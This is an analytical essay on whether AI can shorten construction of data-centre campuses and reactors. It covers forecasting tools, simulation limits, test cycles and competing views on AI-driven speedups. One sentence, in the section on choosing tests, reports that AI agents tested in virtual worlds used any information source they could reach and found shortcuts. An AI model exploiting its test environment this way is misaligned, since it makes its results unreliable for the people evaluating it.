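AI tools can also write schedules. Ten tasks that crews could do in any order have about 3.6 million possible sequences, and a computer can compare far more of them than a person can. *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026), an article in the consulting-firm magazine ThinkSet, says that data-centre builders use such tools to find a new sequence when equipment is late or a design changes. A new sequence works only if the software has all the constraints. If nobody has entered the number of electricians, the software may schedule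 the same crew in two halls at once.

nPlan tested whether its generated schedules looked realistic by showing experts three of them alongside a real one. The experts picked a generated schedule as the real one about 80% of the time. Random guessing would give 75%, so the experts couldn't tell the difference. This shows that the schedules were plausible, but not that crews could build from them or would finish sooner.

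Checking a design for clashes needs less intelligence. Engineers for the structure, pipes and cables each make a three-dimensional model, and software combines the models and looks for objects that overlap or leave too little room for maintenance. A building with 100,000 objects has about five billion pairs, too many for a person to check, but the software can quickly discard pairs that are far apart. The remaining list often includes many trivial overlaps, and machine learning can help rank them. The method only finds errors that are already in the plan, so it can't find a pipe that nobody has drawn or a pump that turns out to be larger than its drawing.

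Language models can compare contracts, permits, change orders and daily reports, which ThinkSet says they do much faster than people. On Project Jupiter, such a tool might have found that the developers had applied for emission limits just below the threshold for a stricter review, and that the schedule depended on a pipeline across state land that they did not have permission to build. It could not have predicted that the land commissioner would refuse permission twice, although it might have found earlier refusals of similar requests.

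ThinkSet gives no error rates for any of these tools, and speed alone is a poor measure of how well they work. To test a document reader, researchers could plant contradictions in real contracts, then count how many the tool finds and how many it reports that don't exist. ThinkSet also warns that a tool can rely on reports that work is finished when it isn't, so people still need to check the site.

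### Forecasts for a data-centre campus and a reactor

The evidence on AI data centres comes mostly from companies selling the tools. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* says that 88% of data-centre projects are delayed before the foundations are laid and that 60% slip by more than three months. The company links these figures to its 750,000 projects, but doesn't say how many were data centres.

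nPlan has also published forecasts for specific projects, based on plans that it reconstructed from public documents. It expects the Chapelcross campus in Scotland, with eight buildings of 120 MW, to finish 44 days after its planned date in March 2035. Dealing with every risk it found would save 43 of those days. But if Scottish ministers took over the planning decision, nPlan estimates an effect of 342 days, almost eight times the delay in its main forecast. The most important event depends on a political decision, and the software can show its cost without being able to predict it.

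Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building the first of four small modular reactors at Darlington in Ontario. S&P Global reports that the first reactor should connect to the grid by 2030. OPG's working plan gives a date of April 2030, but nPlan forecasts August 2032, 840 days later. nPlan says six decisions, including having the commissioning team ready early, could together save 283 days. Even then, the reactor would start in November 2031, ten months after OPG's public target.

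The project has reached nine milestones, and nPlan says its dates were closer than OPG's on six of them. If both were equally accurate, nPlan would be closer on at least six of nine about a quarter of the time. These milestones also provide little evidence about commissioning, where the first AP1000s were delayed by years.

None of these examples is a controlled comparison, so they don't show how a human risk team with the same information would have done, or how the projects would have gone without the tool.

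### Shorter projects or more honest dates

A better forecast doesn't shorten a project unless somebody acts on it. Suppose a data centre has a 24-month plan but will take 32 months to build. If the owner promises 32 months because of an AI tool's forecast, the schedule slip falls from 33% to zero, but the data centre opens on the same day. So researchers have to compare actual build times to find out whether the tool speeds up construction.

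A realistic opening date is still useful because customers can rent computers elsewhere until the site opens, and the owner can avoid paying for chips that would sit idle. It may also prevent a bad investment. Ansar told Fierce Network that a three-month delay can wipe out a data centre's net present value (its expected profit in today's money).

nPlan goes further and describes the delays its model identified as potentially preventable. That doesn't follow, because a team may know that a transformer will be late and have no way to get it sooner. Nor does a delay prove that the team had failed to foresee it.

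If a team acts on a warning and finishes on time, the prediction counts as wrong, so a tool that works well should produce many warnings that turn out false. The company claims that nine in ten predicted delays came true, which suggests that teams prevented few of them. At most one in ten was avoided altogether, though teams may have shortened others without bringing them below a month. Some of the forecasts may also come from projects whose managers never saw them.

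By a rough calculation, such a tool might save about one month on a project that would otherwise be eight months late. This assumes that half of the delay is within the team's control, the tool identifies 48% of that half, and the team avoids half of what the tool identifies (8 × 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.5 ≈ 1). The team could save more time by ordering equipment earlier, though in a shortage this may only move the delay to another developer.

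A forecast could also make a project slower. Pich and colleagues mention the worry that people will use whatever spare time a schedule gives them. An owner can reduce this risk by giving crews an earlier date than the one promised to customers, but crews may stop taking the earlier date seriously if everyone knows it is unrealistic.

The best real-world account so far is by Phillips and colleagues, who report that 18 staff on a group of British rail projects ran nPlan's method alongside the traditional one for a year and found nPlan's easier to use. A team of six then used it to prepare the risk analysis for more than $1 billion of extra work in 12 working days. The managers now require it every month. This is evidence that the tool saves planners' time, but there was no comparison group, and Phillips and colleagues leave its effect on delivery to future work. An owner with many similar data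 centres could test that effect by giving the forecasts to a random half of its project teams and comparing the two halves' build times.

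## Whether better reasoning can replace physical feedback

By a rough estimate, today's planning tools might save one month on a project that runs eight months late. A far more capable AI might save more by working out in advance what engineers now learn from building and testing. Sceptics reply that some failures depend on facts nobody has measured, which reasoning can't supply. If so, engineers can find these failures only through physical feedback, the information that comes from building, testing or operating something.

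### Why reasoning needs measurements

A result from information theory makes the sceptics' second step precise. Let θ be an unknown quantity, such as the temperature at which a seal cracks. Let D be all the relevant records, and P a plan that an AI works out from those records alone. The data-processing inequality says that

I(θ; P) ≤ I(θ; D)

The mutual information I(θ; D) is how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about θ on average. The plan therefore can't contain more information about the seal than the records do. Suppose one batch of seals cracks at 60°C and another at 90°C, but every record of the two batches is identical. Any reasoner, however capable, will reach the same conclusion about both, so someone has to heat a seal to find out at what temperature it cracks.

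The inequality doesn't show how much information the records contain. Even if nobody has tested this seal, the chemistry of its rubber and tests of similar seals may narrow the range a lot. The argument is sound for quantities the records have no bearing on, but it doesn't show how many such quantities a project has.

Salvatier (2017), in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, concluded that even simple jobs involve a surprising number of details that matter, after spending much of his teens replacing fences, digging trenches and building sheds for his father. He thinks nearly every job has its own details, and that people can hardly see them until they have noticed them once. The RAND study of process plants fits this view, since plants ran much closer to capacity when their designers had operating data instead of theory.

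In *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, Rao objects that great detail can come from very little information. His example is an elaborate video generated by code short enough for a 280-character post, although the code also uses libraries. Similarly, an engineer who knows the equations for airflow can calculate thousands of eddies without measuring each one. But this works only with the right rule and the right inputs, and nobody has a short rule that predicts the soil conditions under a particular campus or the quality of each weld in its pipes.

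### What existing records can reveal

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a reasoner could infer a great deal from little data. According to a summary of his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but still wasted most of it. In a passage that the blogger titotal quotes in a reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

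Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames Δt seconds apart, its acceleration is

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/Δt²

Any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so the observer needs a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant. No number of webcam frames would favour Einstein's theory over Newton's, because near the Earth's surface their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a one-metre fall.

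Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would list the right hypothesis, though perhaps not as the most likely one. That could help engineers, because a team has to think of a fault before test results can point to it. A better reasoner might list many more possible faults, turning some unknown unknowns into known risks. It would still need measurements to learn which of those faults a particular power system has.

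Hurricane forecasting is good evidence that existing records can contain more information than people had extracted. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from records of past weather. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reported that the model's three-day forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that, through early September, the model had predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

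However, those records already contained decades of physical feedback from satellites, aircraft and weather stations. Each new forecast also starts from fresh measurements, and forecasters can see within days whether it was wrong. Builders of gigawatt campuses have only a handful of finished sites to learn from, and each took a year or more to build.

Records can also mislead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The problem came to light only when the tool was in real use, although a careful reader of the list of inputs could have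 found it earlier.

### How much testing simulation can replace

Calculation can run far ahead of construction when engineers know the relevant laws. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 worked out which fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. His equation is

v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass with and without fuel. Reaching orbit takes a v of about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 4.5 km/s, roughly what liquid hydrogen and oxygen provide, the fuelled rocket has to weigh about eight times as much as the empty one. At 1 km/s, which is closer to gunpowder, it has to weigh about 12,000 times as much.

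Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years before anyone used them to relay signals reliably around the world. It acknowledges that it picked successful predictions. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke each showed that a machine was possible, but engineers still had to find out how to make it work. For example, Tsiolkovsky's equation does not predict leaks in propellant lines, which SpaceX was still finding through test flights more than a century later.

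Even when the physical laws are well known, a simulation needs accurate inputs. *DED-Agent* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that build a thermal simulation of 3D metal printing from a request in plain language. In one case, the simulated temperatures were off by about 30°C, or 6.6%. The agents flag every value they assume, but the heat from the laser remains uncertain until another agent adjusts the model to fit measurements.

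Chip designers have better inputs because they specify every circuit in software and simulate it at length before manufacture. Yet in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their design worked the first time a factory made it, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives 24% for the survey before the 2024 one and about 30% historically.

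Siemens EDA received answers from 320 people on such projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Sampling error alone would put the true share between roughly 3% and 7%, too small a range to explain the fall since 2024. The earlier fall is less certain because the company changed how it recruited participants that year. Many of the latest respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complex, so the survey doesn't show that chips of the same complexity have become harder to get right. Siemens also sells verification software, so it has an interest in emphasizing the problem.

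Teams in the survey spend about half of project time checking their designs, and nearly all still need another version. This supports the argument for physical feedback less than it seems to, because errors in logic remain a major reason for remaking chips, and the design files contain everything needed to find them. These errors are hard to find because there are so many cases to check. A circuit with just 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible states, and checking a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

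Engineers can avoid some of that work by proving that a whole class of states is safe, and better AI could help them do it. But other faults, such as those in power and timing, depend partly on how the actual silicon behaves. Even without new measurements, better AI could therefore raise the share of chips that work the first time, but probably not to 100%.

AI has not reversed the decline so far. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants had moved beyond pilot projects with AI for verification, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. These figures don't show whether AI helped, because the chips also became more complex. A fair test would compare similar teams working on similar chips with and without AI.

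AI agents can also struggle when a simulator gives them all the feedback they need. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) asked agents to design 26 optical devices and circuits, such as a chip that separates light into four channels by wavelength. The best agents met the engineering targets on only five. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, tested its designs in the simulator about 25 times per task. It produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of those designs performed well enough.

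A lack of physical feedback could not have held these agents back, because the final designs were also evaluated in a simulator. More time may help. Momeni and colleagues gave a weaker model twice the time and 50% more tests, and its valid designs rose from three to six. Some targets may also have been too hard for anyone to meet in the few hours allowed, since the experts' reference designs for the open-ended tasks only had to be valid.

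### Choosing better tests

Even when testing is unavoidable, a good reasoner may need fewer tests. Suppose one of 100 valves is faulty and each test takes a week. A crew that checks one valve at a time needs about 50 weeks on average. If one test can show whether a group of valves contains the faulty one, the crew can halve the suspects each time and finish within seven weeks. No reasoner could guarantee fewer than seven, because six yes-or-no results can distinguish only 2⁶, or 64, valves.

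Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots perform them, rely on the same idea. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested the reasoning part of such a laboratory without the robots. An AI agent had to measure how a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. It received one experiment and a simulator, and could design up to four more. For each property, it had to report a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

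In some of the 93 tasks, the simulator left out something real, such as a glued joint inside the plate or heat escaping through its sides. The table gives the results for those tasks at the models' default settings.

| Model | Share of "95%" ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
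| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| Three open-weight models | 20% to 38% |

The best two models earned their scores by choosing experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, such as heating the plate gently, and not by giving wide ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. At maximum effort, Opus improved its score more than tenfold with the same limit on experiments, but this took many times more reasoning.

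These results are the most direct evidence that better reasoning can learn more from the same number of tests. They also suggest that a reasoner can sometimes work around a fault without identifying it. When Astra did not name the missing physics, 82% of its ranges still contained the true value.

The test was easier than real engineering because the "real" plate was itself a more detailed simulation, and Weston and colleagues had chosen its hidden flaws from problems that experts already know. A real plate could have a flaw that no simulator includes. Agents in a simulated world may also find shortcuts that don't exist in reality. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, tested AI agents in virtual worlds with hidden laws and soon learned that capable agents will use any source of information they can reach.

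A good test also helps only if the reasoner takes the result into account. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that AI systems often keep their first answer when evidence contradicts it. The gap between models in the table suggests that this weakness varies widely, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

### Designing with wider margins

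Engineers can also design for the full range of values a missing measurement might take. If nobody knows whether the next generation of racks will give off 100 or 130 kilowatts of heat, a developer can install cooling for 130 instead of waiting for a prototype. A better reasoner could work out which such margins are worth paying for.

Margins get expensive when several teams add them separately, because they multiply. If each of five linked parts is 20% larger than the next one requires, the first will be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the necessary size. An AI that designed all five together could set one margin for the whole chain.

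A margin also has to protect against the right kind of failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had enough strength but too little resistance to twisting. Wide margins work best when engineers know which quantity matters but are unsure of its value. They protect against problems nobody anticipated only when the extra capacity happens to cover those too.

### Driverless cars and rare events

Waymo's driverless cars show how long unfamiliar situations can keep appearing. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

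An invented example shows why so many miles may not be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual situations, each arising once per billion miles on average. The chance of meeting any particular one within 270 million miles is 1 − e^(−0.27), or about 24%. After that distance, the fleet will have met about 237 and missed 763, so it will still meet a new one about every 1.3 million miles.

But a human driver who had never seen that closure would probably have known not to drive around the police. With better reasoning, the cars might also have applied a general rule to the unfamiliar scene and needed fewer miles to learn to handle it. They also don't need to foresee everything to be useful. Waymo calculates that they have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

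Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars to explain why progress can be slow even when a technology improves with experience. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, completed a similar loop in hours by playing against itself. The loop took more than two decades for cars because developers could safely expand the driving only a little in each round.

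### Answers that a computer can check

AI's fastest gains in 2026 came in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software. In September, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. If one check takes a second, an agent could make more than 300,000 checks in that time, while a project with three-month test cycles gets only eight in two years.

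Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this difference will limit what AI can learn without real-world use. An isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would get better at the benchmarks but not at other work. New abilities in other work would depend on companies using AI and collecting data on the results.

The evidence for such a sharp division is mixed. METR reported in November that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Skills learned on checkable problems, such as looking for errors in one's own reasoning, could also help with physical design. But unlike a proof accepted by a computer, a design that passes every simulation still needs checking, because the simulation could be wrong.

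### How many test cycles reasoning could remove

An invented project shows how much depends on this. It has 12 months of design followed by 24 months of building and testing, which consist of eight cycles of three months. In each cycle the crew builds something, tests it and fixes what went wrong. If AI speeds up design by a factor of s and the project needs n cycles of c months each, the total time is

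T = 12/s + nc

Making design ten times faster cuts the total from 36 months to 25.2 (1.2 + 24). If AI also halves the number of cycles, the total falls to 13.2 months (1.2 + 12).

| Test cycles | Total with 12 months of design | Total with 1.2 months of design |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 months | 25.2 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 13.2 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 7.2 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 4.2 months |

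Even instant design would leave 24 months of building and testing. Halving the number of cycles without speeding up design saves 12 months, slightly more than the 10.8 months saved by designing ten times as fast. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many cycles better reasoning can remove.

Removing a whole cycle is harder than finding most of its faults. Suppose a cycle would have revealed five faults, and AI has an 80% chance of finding each one in advance, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it misses any, the crew still has to stop for repairs, though the repairs will probably be shorter.

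Some of the work is also necessary however good the design is. If building the project once takes 12 of the 24 months and repeating work takes the other 12, halving the repeats gives a total of 1.2 + 12 + 6 = 19.2 months instead of 13.2. Regulators and customers will also want to see a finished reactor or power system pass its tests, even if an AI correctly predicts that it will.

But AI could shorten cycles as well as remove them. If one month of each three-month cycle is spent working out what failed and redesigning it, thinking ten times faster cuts the cycle to 2.1 months. The project then takes 1.2 + 8 × 2.1 = 18 months, even with all eight cycles. Sceptics who treat building and testing as purely physical work overlook this saving.

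### What each position implies for construction times

Neither Salvatier nor Yudkowsky forecasts construction times, but their arguments imply different ones. If Salvatier is right, AI will speed up design but still discover many details only on site. The hypothetical project would take about 25 months, or somewhat less with faster redesign, and later copies would be quicker because the crew would already know where to look for problems. If engineering knowledge is as easy to infer as Yudkowsky suggests physics is, one or two cycles might be enough, and the project could take four to seven months.

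Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, partly because organisations change slowly. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that better AI can't remove limits that lie outside the AI system.

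On this view, the invented project would still take close to 36 months at most firms for years, because few would reorganise their work around AI. The chip survey fits that prediction, since it found widespread use of AI but little broad integration. Data-centre developers may adapt faster than most, because they are often new companies with a strong incentive to open their sites early.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker as a forecast of how long a project takes once a firm has adopted the tools. Slow adoption would delay the speedup for most projects, but it would not stop the leading developers from building quickly.

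Davidson and Hadshar (2025) accept in *The Industrial Explosion* that a shortage of physical equipment for experiments can hold back technology, but they expect AI to overcome this by increasing the supply. At first, AI would direct human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time. Then robots would build factories that make more robots, which could run far more experiments.

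By one estimate, the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would be twice as productive, firms three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work, which multiplies to 12. This probably counts some gains twice, since the best firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Higher output also wouldn't speed up each project by the same factor. An economy with ten times the output might build ten campuses at once, each in nearly the usual time, because extra crews on a single site would get in each other's way.

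For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how quickly robots could double in number. In the first, American manufacturing used equipment and buildings worth $5.4 trillion to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its equipment and buildings are worth. (They print these figures as billions.) They think better management by AI would reduce this to a year or less. In the second, a $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months.

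They acknowledge that construction times make the second figure unrealistic. Factories now take one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories within weeks. They settle on an initial doubling time of about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. Their forecast for an individual factory in the early years is therefore fairly close to present practice.

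The speed-up comes later, as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots must double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it will fall below a week after

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 5.9 years

It would take two years with one doubling per step instead of three, and almost ten years with five. Builders would eventually have to finish new factories in days or weeks.

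This calculation assumes that experience always makes production cheaper. It did in the industries Davidson and Hadshar list, but American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on growth speed on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence. It cites instead Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system in an economy with plentiful robots, whose capacity he found could double within weeks. Solar panels already have one of the best construction records, so his result applies less to reactors or chip factories.

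Robots also help most with tests that can run in parallel. A hundred robots can test a hundred pumps at once, but they can't finish a three-month endurance test in a day. If each test depends on the result of the last, adding robots doesn't reduce the number of test cycles.

The next table applies each position to the invented 36-month project. The first three rows are inferences from these writers' arguments, not forecasts they have made.

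| Position | Early effect of advanced AI | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Salvatier | About 18 to 25 months for a first version | Shorter for copies |
| Yudkowsky | 4 to 7 months | Limited mainly by the time it takes to build once |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Close to 36 months at most firms | Gradual reduction over decades |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Still a year or more for a complex factory | Days or weeks |

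The number of test cycles would be better evidence of which position is right than completion dates, which also depend on permits, suppliers and grid connections. Chip designers already count their test cycles, and most still need several versions before production. That is evidence against a large reduction in cycles so far, though chips have become harder to design and few teams use AI throughout the process. Developers of AI campuses could similarly report how many times each power and cooling system failed its tests before passing.
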